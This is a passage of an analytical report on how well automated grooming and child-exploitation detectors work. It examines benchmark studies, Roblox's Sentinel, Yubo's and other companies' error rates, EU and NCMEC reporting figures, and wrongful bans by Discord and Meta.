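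Tests on recent chats from a live service avoid some of these problems. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million messages from public servers of four Roblox games. The team divided them into blocks of 50 lines, labelled 2,000 blocks by hand, and compared four language models on those. The best, gpt-oss-120b, then screened all 38,856 blocks and marked 7,254 (19%) as unsafe. The team read marked messages to check whether they really were unsafe and why, until no new types of problem appeared.

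The 19% is not a rate of grooming, because the unsafe category also covers bullying, violence, self-harm and the sharing of personal information, and it includes the model's mistakes. The recordings come from public chat, whereas grooming usually moves to private messages. Still, the study shows that researchers can test detectors on current children's chat without relying on decoys. Kaushik and Hasan acknowledge that their method can miss subtle or rare cases, because people checked only what the model had flagged. A company that sends only flagged conversations to moderators can miss cases for the same reason.

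Neither study tested the strongest language models now available, so these results do not show the limit of what software can do.

### Decoys, police officers and real victims

The volunteers in the Perverted Justice chats wanted evidence, and according to Chehbouni and colleagues, they often tried to get offenders to write explicitly and arrange a meeting, which a real child would not do. Vogt and colleagues cite linguists who found that the decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion present in real cases. An and colleagues report that offenders also assess risk, arrange meetings and control the conversation differently with real adolescents than with adults who impersonate them. A detector trained on decoys may therefore expect explicit language too often and miss offenders who use threats.

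Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, compared three groups of chats, in which offenders talked to real victims, decoys or police officers. They divided the chats into windows of four messages and used human ratings of twelve grooming strategies, such as compliments and demands for secrecy, to grade each window's risk. Windows with more strategies counted as riskier. They trained three language models separately on each group to sort the windows into moderate, significant and severe risk.

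The models detected moderate risk well, with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.90. For significant risk, scores fell to 0.46 to 0.49 in police chats, 0.39 to 0.43 in victims' chats, and 0.26 to 0.27 in decoy chats. Scores for severe risk ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. The models often rated dangerous passages too low because the offender wrote indirectly, without explicit sexual language, or used words that were not in the models' vocabulary.

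*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) tested a model that predicted a numerical risk score. Its errors were largest for severe risk, particularly in chats with real victims, where the mean squared error was 9.1. A typical prediction there was off by about three points on a scale that adds one point for each grooming strategy fully present, compared with about 1.1 points for moderate risk in the same chats.

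The two studies differ on which group's chats are hardest for detectors. Decoy chats had the lowest overall scores in the first, while victims' chats had the largest errors for severe risk in the second. Both studies trained and tested each model on chats from the same group, so they don't show how well a detector trained on decoys would protect real children. They also used only chats with offenders and therefore provide no false positive rates. Their clearest lesson for oversight is that moderators may never see some of the most dangerous passages if a company sends them only the highest-scoring ones.

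### Errors by language, age and sexual orientation

None of the grooming tests described here reports error rates separately by language, age or sexual orientation. An and colleagues note that most models are trained on English data and may produce false positives and miss cases in other languages and cultures. In decoy chats, the supposed child is an adult, so the data cannot show whether detectors work equally well for ten-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds.

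The best evidence on how detectors perform across languages comes from tests on hate speech. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested how well five open moderation systems ranked hateful messages above similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems were better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a vendor.

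False positive rates alone can hide gaps in performance between languages. A system that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which produces few false accusations but leaves its speakers unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated when they considered only false positives. A company therefore also needs to measure recall for each language.

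Detectors can also mistake harmless speech for harmful speech. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In another study, a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. These systems were designed to detect abusive language, not grooming, so the differences may not be the same size in grooming detectors. But a grooming detector that reacts to sexual words could make the same kind of mistake.

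Chehbouni and colleagues fear that a detector would make more errors about some groups than others, and name LGBTQI+ people and people who often date online among those at risk. They also describe how better data could introduce bias. If developers train a detector on chats from criminal convictions, and the courts convict some groups disproportionately, the detector could learn to associate those groups' way of writing with grooming. They conclude that law enforcement should never use such a system directly. They did not measure errors for any of these groups, so their concern is plausible but untested.

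### Conversations missing from the benchmarks

A detector's false positive rate applies only to the kinds of normal chat in the test. Vogt and colleagues warn that PANC contains no conversations between people with a deep relationship. Its only intimate chats come from Omegle, where the users had just met. Tests on PANC therefore don't measure how often a detector wrongly flags family conversations, or messages between two fifteen-year-olds in love who write about sex, secrets and their parents. PANC also lacks counselling conversations, in which a counsellor may ask a child about loneliness and trouble at home and promise confidentiality.

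PANC lacks children's conversations with relatives and coaches. This gap matters most when a company searches only for adults who write to children, because that search will include those conversations. The researchers measured SCoRL's false positive rate of 0.48% on chat-room conversations between strangers.

Sabadin and colleagues propose testing detectors on pairs of conversations that use the same words but differ in purpose. In their example, an unknown adult asks a child to hide their chats from the child's mother, and an older sibling who is planning a surprise sends the same message. Only the sender and the context reveal the difference. The researchers know of no public collection of such pairs for grooming in any language.

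To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of teenage couples' conversations, a tester would need to run it on only about 600 of them, provided it flagged none. These conversations are hard to obtain because they are private and may contain sexual messages from minors, which many countries forbid researchers to possess.

Even a broader benchmark would quickly become outdated. The PAN chats date from 2012 or earlier and contain no emojis, and young people's language has changed a great deal since. Vogt and colleagues did not consider their detectors ready for real use. They argue that developers must adapt a detector to each service, keep retraining and monitoring it, and set its threshold only after assessing the effects of false alarms and missed cases on that service.

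## What figures from deployed systems show

Companies that run grooming detectors could measure much of what the benchmarks miss, because they have records of real conversations and of their moderators' decisions about them. Few publish the results. Roblox has described its detector in detail but gives no error rate. Yubo publishes the share of grooming flags that its moderators dismiss, but not how many cases the software misses. Most other published figures count reports to NCMEC, many of which police cannot use.

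### How Roblox Sentinel works

Sentinel has run on Roblox since late 2024, and other companies can now download and adapt it. According to Roblox, more than 111 million people use its service each day and send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages. Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots. It turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding. Messages with similar meaning and style get similar lists.

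Sentinel then compares each embedding with two collections of examples. The benign index holds chat from long-standing users with no record of safety violations. The harmful index holds about 13,000 examples from conversations in which human moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. Sentinel measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. According to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids*, a message's score is its similarity to the harmful examples divided by its similarity to the benign ones. In Roblox's illustration, a greeting matches the benign index and a question about where someone is from matches the harmful one, although children often ask each other that. Sentinel discards messages that resemble neither.

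The next step is to look at how a user's scores vary over time. An average would hide a few dangerous messages among many harmless ones, so Sentinel uses skewness, which measures how far a few extreme scores stretch the distribution to one side:

skewness = average of (s − m)³ / d³

Here s is the score of each message, m is the user's average score and d is the standard deviation. Suppose one user sends 97 messages that score 0.1 and three that score 0.9, while another sends 50 that score 0.1 and 50 that score 0.148. Both users average 0.124, but skewness is 5.5 for the user with the three high scores and 0 for the other. Sending ten times as many messages in the same proportions would not change either user's skewness, so people who chat a lot do not look riskier just because they have more matches.

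A single odd message among 100 harmless ones would also produce high skewness. Roblox says that one message is not enough for a flag and that the pattern has to continue, so Sentinel must apply another condition that the company does not specify.

Once the pattern is strong enough, Sentinel flags the user to trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents, who investigate the case. Roblox uses their decisions to update the examples in the indexes. This helps Sentinel keep up with new language, but it can also preserve old mistakes. If nobody catches a groomer, their messages never enter the harmful index. If an earlier filter wrongly penalised some users for their dialect, their harmless chat may stay out of the benign index.

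### What Roblox has not published

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC, or fewer than seven a day. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel's proactive approach and says it caught many of them before a user could report them, but it does not define what counts as a case. The other 65% presumably came from user reports and Roblox's other moderation tools.

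Neither figure measures how often Sentinel is wrong. If analysts opened 66 flags a day to produce those reports, one flag in ten led to a report, but if they opened 660, only one in a hundred did. Even the share of opened flags that led to a report would only approximate precision, since analysts may confirm a violation that does not justify a report.

Roblox's engineers favoured recall over precision. According to InfoQ, Sentinel produces candidates for closer investigation, so human experts have to screen every suspicious case. If Sentinel wrongly flagged one in 10,000 users each day, analysts would receive about 11,100 false flags a day. At five minutes each, screening them would take 925 hours, the work of about 116 people on eight-hour days. A pattern that builds up over weeks probably takes longer than five minutes to judge. Roblox has not published a recall figure either, so outsiders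 can't tell whether it achieved high recall.

Version 2.0 makes Sentinel easier to check. ROOST, an organisation for open safety software whose founding members include Roblox, says the new version lets a company test Sentinel on its own labelled conversations. It also shows reviewers why the software raised a case. This could help with a weakness seen in the PAN contest, where detectors were much better at finding predators than at finding the lines that identified them as predators. But neither ROOST nor Roblox gives a precision figure for either version. The available evidence therefore supports using Sentinel as Roblox describes, to queue cases for expert review, but not letting its flags suspend accounts automatically.

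### What Yubo means by 87% accuracy

Five companies supplied data for the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse. Only Yubo gave an error rate for grooming. Its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* (2025) presents the 2024 result as an accuracy rate of about 87%.

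This figure is really precision, as judged by Yubo's own staff. Accuracy in the usual sense would be close to 100% for almost any detector on a service where grooming is rare. The European Commission follows Yubo's 87% with the 92% accuracy that Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues calculated from benchmark studies, although the two figures measure different things.

Precision doesn't measure how many cases the software missed. Yubo confirmed 3,742 cases of child solicitation in the EU in 2024. If its software found all of them, its recall was 90% if there were 4,158 actual cases, but only 10% if there were 37,420. Moderators could have dismissed 13% of the flags in either case.

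Yubo's 87% precision is surprisingly high next to the benchmark results. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were grooming, a detector with 98% recall could reach that precision only by wrongly flagging no more than about 1 normal conversation in 68,000. SCoRL, the detector that learned when to raise the alarm, wrongly flagged about 1 in 210. A detector with SCoRL's error rates would reach 87% only if about 1 in 32 of the conversations it examined were grooming. Yubo may examine only a small, risky set of conversations, or its software may flag only blatant cases and miss many others. Its report gives neither the number of conversations examined nor the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

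The figure also depends on how accurately the moderators judge. If they confirm every real case but also half of the false flags, an apparent precision of 87% means a true precision of 74%. If they instead confirm 90% of real cases and 5% of false flags, like the moderator in the earlier arithmetic, true precision is 96%. Yubo has other specialists check its moderators' work but does not publish how often they disagree.

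Moderators' actions don't show exactly how often they found grooming. A moderator may suspect grooming but lack the evidence to act, or may act on a flagged conversation because it breaks some other rule. The Commission describes the 87% as cases that moderators confirmed to be grooming, which goes slightly further than Yubo's own wording supports.

The improvement from 20% to 13% may have come from a better detector, or Yubo may have raised the threshold and accepted more missed cases. Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child in 2023, compared with 3,742 solicitation cases in 2024. That drop is consistent with a higher threshold, but it could also reflect fewer offenders or a different way of counting.

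Yubo had not added newer figures to its page on EU reporting by August 2026. It lists a general transparency report for 2025, and its summary of the year contains another 87% figure. Yubo defines this as the share of all alerts and reports that came from proactive detection, so it does not measure the accuracy of grooming flags. Yubo became an adults-only service in 2025, so any later grooming figure would describe a service with far fewer children.

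### Error rates that cannot be compared

The other companies' error rates in the Commission's report are for images and videos, so they are of little use for judging grooming detectors. They do show how much an error rate depends on which numerator and denominator a company chooses.

| Company | Error rate in 2023 | Error rate in 2024 | How the company calculated it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
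| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flags | Images and videos found by hash matching |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, divided by appeals | Images and videos |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Content restored and account actions reversed, divided by content acted on | Images and videos |
| Microsoft | None | None | It considered its data insufficient | Images and videos |
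| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, divided by all flags | Grooming and, according to the Commission, new CSAM |

LinkedIn's 0% comes from dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, which is undefined. Google's percentages are based on fewer than 2,000 flags a year, of which 18 were wrong in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Meta's are based on millions of items, but they include a mistake only if Meta reverses it, so mistakes that users never appeal are usually left out.

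These methods can give very different error rates for the same system. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts. Moderators dismiss 130 of the flags and suspend the other 870 accounts, 50 of them by mistake. Twenty users appeal, and the company reinstates five. Google's and Yubo's method gives an error rate of 13%, Meta's gives 0.6% and LinkedIn's gives 25%. None of them gives the share of suspended users who are innocent, which is 5.7%.

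The European Commission says that the figures measure only the technology, not human review. That describes the figures from Google and Yubo, which use their reviewers' decisions to grade the software, but Meta's figure also depends on who appeals and how Meta decides those appeals. The Commission also equates 99% precision for Thorn's image classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate would produce 99% precision only if at least 9% of the images examined were abuse material.

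Meta also uses a classifier to detect grooming, based on the language of messages and data about them, but gave the Commission no error rate for it. Other disclosures suggest that Meta's flags are very broad. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, a summary of companies' replies to a US inquiry in 2026, records that Meta had identified more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts with potentially suspicious behaviour. Meta removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or requesting sexual images from minors. If the two Instagram figures cover comparable periods, Meta removed about one account for every 1,000 it considered potentially suspicious. Such a broad label might justify hiding children's profiles from a flagged account, but not suspending the account.

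Companies may also know more than they publish. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports trial testimony by the cybersecurity researcher Brian Levine about Meta's internal documents. According to Levine, Meta knew of about 8 million accounts that had interacted inappropriately with children, and minors made up about 31% of those accounts' friends. These figures come from one side's evidence in a lawsuit, but an outsider would need counts like these to estimate how many cases a detector misses.

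### Whether the scanning is proportionate

Part of the European Commission's task was to judge whether the EU's exemption from its privacy rules, which allowed this scanning, was proportionate. It had to weigh the protection of children against the privacy and other rights of everyone whose messages the companies scan. It found the data insufficient for a definitive answer but saw "no indications that the derogation [exemption] is not proportionate". It pointed to thousands of identified children and millions of images and videos removed from circulation. It also rejected any numerical test based on the number of children rescued, because abuse does so much harm to each child.

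In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues that lawmakers must show that an intrusion is necessary and effective, and cannot rely on a lack of evidence against it. He also stresses the Commission's admission that it could not clearly link companies' reports to convictions.

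Breyer is right that incomplete data cannot show that the scanning is proportionate, but they cannot show that it is useless either. Sweden counted 232 convictions from NCMEC reports between 2022 and 2024, and Estonia counted 18, so some reports lead to convictions. Neither country separated grooming cases from image cases.

Breyer's reading of Yubo's error rate is less convincing. He warns that it means moderators view the private messages of thousands of innocent users and that companies may wrongly report them to the police. If all of Yubo's confirmed EU grooming cases in 2023 and 2024 began as software flags, moderators dismissed about 2,250 other flags in that period. Those users did lose privacy. But the error rate counts only flags on which moderators took no action, so it is not evidence of wrongful police reports. Those would come from false flags that moderators mistakenly confirmed,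 and Yubo publishes no figure for them. Breyer also takes the exclusion of human review to mean that the software is even less accurate than the figures suggest, but Yubo's 13% already describes the software before moderators correct its errors.

### The growth in grooming reports

NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024, according to the European Commission. Over the same period, EU-related reports of all kinds fell from 1.5 million to 0.95 million, so grooming's share rose from 0.5% to 11%.

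The number of reports depends partly on what companies look for and what they must report, so a 14-fold increase does not necessarily mean that grooming became 14 times as common. In 2024 a US law, the REPORT Act, began requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links this law to another large increase in 2025, when reports of online enticement worldwide rose by 158% to 1.4 million. The law cannot explain the fourfold increase in the EU between 2022 and 2023, because it did not yet exist.

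The enticement total also combines very different cases. It includes more than 80,000 reports of sextortion, some of them about offenders who obtain a nude image from a teenage boy and immediately demand money. In more than 800 reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child. Other reports involve attempts that never got beyond a few messages.

Reports can fall while abuse continues. EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services dropped from about 1 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes the drop partly to end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading messages. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a drop of about 58% in EU-related reports after privacy rules first prohibited voluntary detection in December 2020. An exemption later permitted such detection but expired on 3 April 2026, so a fall in reports after that date would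 be weak evidence that abuse had declined.

The number of children police identify would be a better measure of success, but few countries publish it for grooming. In the Commission's data, Italy identified 121 children in grooming cases in 2022, 163 in 2023 and 135 in 2024. These figures cover only one country and may include children police found without a company's report. Still, they rose far less than the number of grooming reports across the EU.

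### How many reports police can use

Most police figures combine grooming reports with the far more numerous image reports. In a reply to a parliamentary question (Bundestag, 2025), the German government said that 106,353 of the reports from NCMEC in 2024 were relevant under German criminal law. Another Bundestag paper gives the total as 205,728, so 52% were relevant. Holger Münch, head of the Federal Criminal Police Office, says in heise online's *Sexual abuse* that the office passed cases from these reports to state authorities about 16,000 times.

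Not all of the other 48% were software errors. Sweden told the Commission that some reports concern acts that are not crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports about one user may become a single police case. Breyer cites German police and a former EU commissioner for an error rate of 50% to 75%, but a report that is irrelevant under one country's law may still describe what happened accurately.

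Other countries' figures are equally hard to convert into a precision rate. Denmark opened 2,097 cases in 2024 after receiving 10,918 reports, or about one case for every five reports. In 2022 it opened one for every three. Most countries did not say how many reports were suitable for investigation. Sweden ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with NCMEC reports that its police had not prioritised, some of them from 2018. A child who needed help when a company sent one of the 2018 reports might have waited five years, even if the detector, the moderator and NCMEC had all acted immediately.

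More specific evidence on grooming comes from Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, which summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies' reports in 2025:

- Meta sent nearly 1.2 million reports of online enticement and child sex trafficking with "consistency and quality issues", and police could not pursue many of them.
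- Snapchat sent more than 143,900 enticement reports with quality problems, and some reports involving chats lacked substantive information. Where police gave feedback, they considered over 80% of the reports unusable.
- Discord left out locations or account details for people in the chats it reported.
- Roblox failed to identify child victims in reports about chats.

The Snapchat figure is the most striking, but the summary does not give the number of reports that received feedback, and police may be more likely to comment on bad ones. Snap had already halved its escalations to NCMEC after tightening its policies in 2024, so sending fewer reports evidently did not solve the problem. In a passage on Meta's enticement and trafficking reports, The Washington Times (2026) states that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information.

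NCMEC also criticised Meta for failing to deal with false positives from its "adult classifier", which looks for users who may be lying about their age. These mistakes also affect grooming detection, which depends on users' ages.

An unusable report can still be correct. More than 90% of the reports from X.AI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, were originally unusable to police because they contained too little information about the users. X.AI later resent all of them with better details, including locations. Counting the original reports as false positives would have treated missing user information as a detection error.

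None of the 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data that Amazon sent in 2025 gave police a location or a suspect. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon concluded after human review that 99.6% were false positives and that only 4,376 contained CSAM. These reports concerned images, so they do not measure the error rate of grooming detectors, but they show how many false reports a company can send when it does not confirm its software's flags first.

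Bad reports can also lead police to ignore good ones. According to Hughes, Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified that about two-thirds of the US police units for internet crimes against children had at one point declined to accept Meta's tips because of their poor quality. She had complained to Meta in 2023 about repeated reports of viral images and memes, and about hacked accounts that led investigators to the original owners. Most of these problems involved images, but a unit that refuses a company's tips may also miss the grooming cases among them.

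Neither NCMEC nor the Senate Judiciary Committee separates reports that a person checked from reports that software sent alone, so their figures don't show whether human review makes reports more useful to police. In 2025 NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals, which contained enough information for police to act on, and more than 4.5 million as "informational", which lacked detail or repeated widely shared images. Those counts cover all types of abuse, and the classification depends on a report's contents, not on who reviewed it. NCMEC's criticism of Roblox's chat reports may mostly concern reports made without Sentinel, whose flags Roblox's analysts check. Sentinel contributed to only about 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025, while Roblox sent more than 65,000 over the whole year.

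Meta replied that the facts were more nuanced than NCMEC's letter suggested, and that its large number of reports reflected its investment in detection. NCMEC has since said, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, that all eight companies have significantly improved their reporting and that police are receiving more usable reports. It gave no new percentages.

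Many of the improvements concern what a report contains. Snapchat now plans to include evidence that the reported user knew the child's age, and Meta is adding locations and more of the surrounding conversation. A moderator who has just read the chat could check that the report includes such details before sending it. Roblox is also changing its reporting threshold to reduce the number of unusable reports. If it reports only stronger cases, police will have less to sort through, but some real grooming cases may never reach them.

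## What case reports show about wrongful and missed interventions

Press reports and court papers cover far fewer cases than the companies' statistics, but they give more detail about what happened to users who lost accounts and children who were not protected in time. Most of the documented wrongful bans concern images or whole accounts, so they are better evidence of how companies handle flags than of how often grooming detectors are wrong.

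### How Discord banned 8,400 accounts by mistake

Discord, a chat service, compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags close matches as well as exact ones. From May 2026, it also flagged harmless pictures such as chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft screenshots. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* offers a likely explanation. Perceptual hashing often reduces an image to a pattern of light and dark blocks, and many grids have similar patterns. Discord has not published its algorithm, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

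Discord expected some false matches, so its software was supposed to pause a user's uploads while staff checked the image, according to a company statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. A bug made the software ban the accounts instead. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the users, but the same bug kept the bans in place.

*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that about 8,200 users lost their accounts this way between May and early July, and another 200 in a single weekend. Discord did not notice the problem until that weekend. One user claimed that Discord had permanently suspended an account for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

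Published accounts differ on what the reviewers did. PhotographyTalk states that no human ever saw thousands of the cases, but also repeats Discord's statement that staff had cleared them. *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a post by the user donn on the site Tildes, reproduces Discord's full thread, which supports the second version. If that version is right, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because the reviewers had already decided correctly. A daily list of accounts that staff had cleared but the software still banned could have exposed the bug in May.

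Discord also wrote that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken". That is not quite accurate even for the intended procedure, which was to pause a user's uploads before review and ban the user only after it. The bug caused bans before review, when only the pause should have applied.

Discord says it has restored every affected account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records the accounts as reinstated. But Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that X users attached a note to Discord's post disputing this. The article also notes that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the wrongful bans affected about 1 in 24,000 of them. That figure can't serve as the detector's false positive rate, because it leaves out any innocent users whose uploads the software paused correctly and then released, and because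 Discord has not published how many images it scanned.

### One wrong match can spread to many users

In January 2025, Discord wrongly and permanently banned users under its child safety rules after they had replied to, forwarded or reacted to an announcement of a new character costume in the game Marvel Rivals. TechIssuesToday (2025) inferred the cause from users' accounts. Its follow-up article reported that a Discord employee had confirmed on Reddit that the company gave people affected by "the Marvel Rivals issue" three months of its paid subscription. Neither article gives the number of bans.

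In 2025, a wrong judgement about a single announcement apparently affected everyone who had interacted with it. Users who explained this connection to Discord's support staff got their accounts back, because it accounted for the whole wave. In 2026, each user had posted their own image, so a similar explanation would have given staff no new information.

Meta's rules allow errors to spread in a similar way. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, found that a July 2025 change lets the company disable an account for liking or saving content that breaks its child abuse rules. Earlier rules mentioned only restrictions on some features. If Meta mislabels a popular family photo, the mistake could affect people who never posted anything.

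A chat detector could also repeat a mistake many times. Children often copy and paste the same joke or game invitation, so one misread message could produce thousands of flags within a day. A moderator who sees the flags one at a time may not notice that they all come from the same copied message.

### Meta's bans for child exploitation

More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans by Meta, many of them over alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes Lucia (a pseudonym), a 21-year-old in Texas whose account Instagram suspended for just over two weeks over such an allegation. Meta never identified the post that led to the suspension. Lucia wondered whether the software had reacted to a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case, without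 explaining why.

An appeal could make things worse. David, from Aberdeen, appealed on the day Instagram suspended him, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to a BBC story reproduced by Muffett (2025) in *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*.

Human review did not reliably correct these mistakes either. Instagram banned Ryan, a former teacher in London, in May 2025. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account. This single case cannot show how often reviewers err.

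Hackers can also make an innocent person look guilty. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material, according to *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. In such a case the software may have detected real abuse material, so blocking the account at once could be right even though the owner is not responsible.

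Appeals also failed when Meta banned users for other or unstated reasons. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online, waited a week before Meta refused her appeal against a ban for fraud and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes that appeal as automated. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Meta refused Jasmine Ault of Toronto's appeal within minutes in September 2026 and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. The speed suggests that software closed the case, though Meta has not explained how it decided.

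These accounts are in some tension with Meta's stated policy. Meta (2026) announced in March that software would take over more content enforcement, but that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This does not guarantee that a person reads every appeal.

### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

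Responding to critics, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that the company's newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the newer tools, but they do show that Meta's appeals process failed to correct the older tools' mistakes.

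*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a later statement in which Meta described the 13% as an average from its latest tests. The average does not separate out grooming or child exploitation, and Meta has not published the number of mistakes behind it. If staff made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the new tools would make 87, but if staff made ten, the tools would make about nine. The figure also doesn't measure how well anyone handles appeals.

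If software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but takes twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74%. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models have replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests, and that Meta plans to exceed 90% for some types of content. Employees quoted by Harrison Dupré describe review teams with half or two-thirds of their former staff and say that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Better detection would not make up for that if nobody remained to hear from users the software had misjudged.

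More than 60,000 people signed a 2026 petition for human review of appeals. The group behind it sells or provides help with recovering accounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong, though the group's interest in the issue does not make the individual cases false.

### What carries over to chat

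Discord's false matches arose because perceptual hashing can match a harmless image, such as a chessboard, to an abuse image. A grooming detector that classifies text makes different mistakes, such as flagging a grandfather's request for beach photos as grooming.

The steps after a flag are much the same. The company still needs software to apply the right measure to the right account, carry out a reviewer's decision and undo a mistake everywhere it took effect. For instance, if Meta bans an adult from three services because of one Instagram conversation, it has to restore access to all three when an appeal succeeds.

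Mistakes about chat messages are likely to be harder to correct than mistakes about images. A reviewer can see that a picture of a chessboard is not child abuse, as Discord's staff evidently did. In the invented example, the cousin planning a surprise party needs a reviewer to believe something that appears nowhere in the messages. He also can't easily appeal to the public as the Minecraft players did, because showing the evidence would expose a child's private conversation. A wave of wrongful grooming bans could therefore stay hidden longer than Discord's wrongful bans did.

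### Harm to adults who are innocent

In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit in California, called Meta's accusation of child exploitation "vile". Her work includes speaking up for children who have been assaulted. Lucia wanted to work as a lawyer in juvenile justice. Both were distressed, even though a ban notice goes only to the account holder. If an employer or a child's parents also learned of the accusation, the damage could last well beyond the ban.

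Lost income is easier to document. Talon Doak, a musician in Calgary, lost his business account under the child exploitation label. Meta told him that an appeal would take one or two days, but he had waited about 130 days without an answer when he spoke to CTV News for *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients and contact with more than 5,000 followers after a ban over "account integrity". A ban for child exploitation would cut a shop off from its customers in the same way.

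A ban can also cut adults off from support. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to private Facebook patient groups for 12 days over an alleged cybersecurity violation. He told the BBC that advice from members had made a difference to other patients' treatment. If all of a person's contacts are on one service, a ban may also leave that person unable to tell them where to write instead.

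Ryan feared that the police would knock on his door, and others have actually been investigated. PhotographyTalk recounts a case reported in 2022 in which Google's software flagged a father's medical photos of his son as abuse material. Police investigated and cleared him, but they had no power over Google's decision, and the company still refused to restore his account.

### Harm to children and investigations

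A wrongful cut-off also affects the child at the other end of the conversation. Lucia used Instagram to send videos to her younger sister, so the suspension interrupted that contact. The sisters could probably find another way to talk, but a teenager who confides in a coach, a youth worker or an older friend may have no other contact details for them. None of the Discord or Meta cases documents a child harmed this way, so this risk rests more on reasoning than on evidence. It is greatest for children who have few adults they trust.

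An alert to a parent can also put the child in danger. If software flags a counsellor who is talking with a gay teenager about coming out, the alert may lead a hostile parent to read the conversation. In 2021 Apple dropped a similar feature, which would have notified parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude image, after critics warned that it could expose gay and transgender children or endanger children with abusive parents. Apple released only the warnings shown to children. Its decision shows that a large company took the risk seriously, but not how many children would have been harmed.

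When the suspicion is correct, acting too openly can hurt an investigation. A suspended offender knows that someone has noticed, and can delete messages from his phone or warn other offenders. Since 2024, US law has required a company that reports a case to NCMEC to preserve the reported material for a year, but this does not preserve files on the suspect's own devices or conversations that have moved to another company's app. Police may therefore prefer a short delay before the suspect learns of a ban, while the child needs the contact to stop at once. A company can partly meet both needs by saving the conversation before it acts and giving the suspect a notice without details, though the sudden silence may still alert him.

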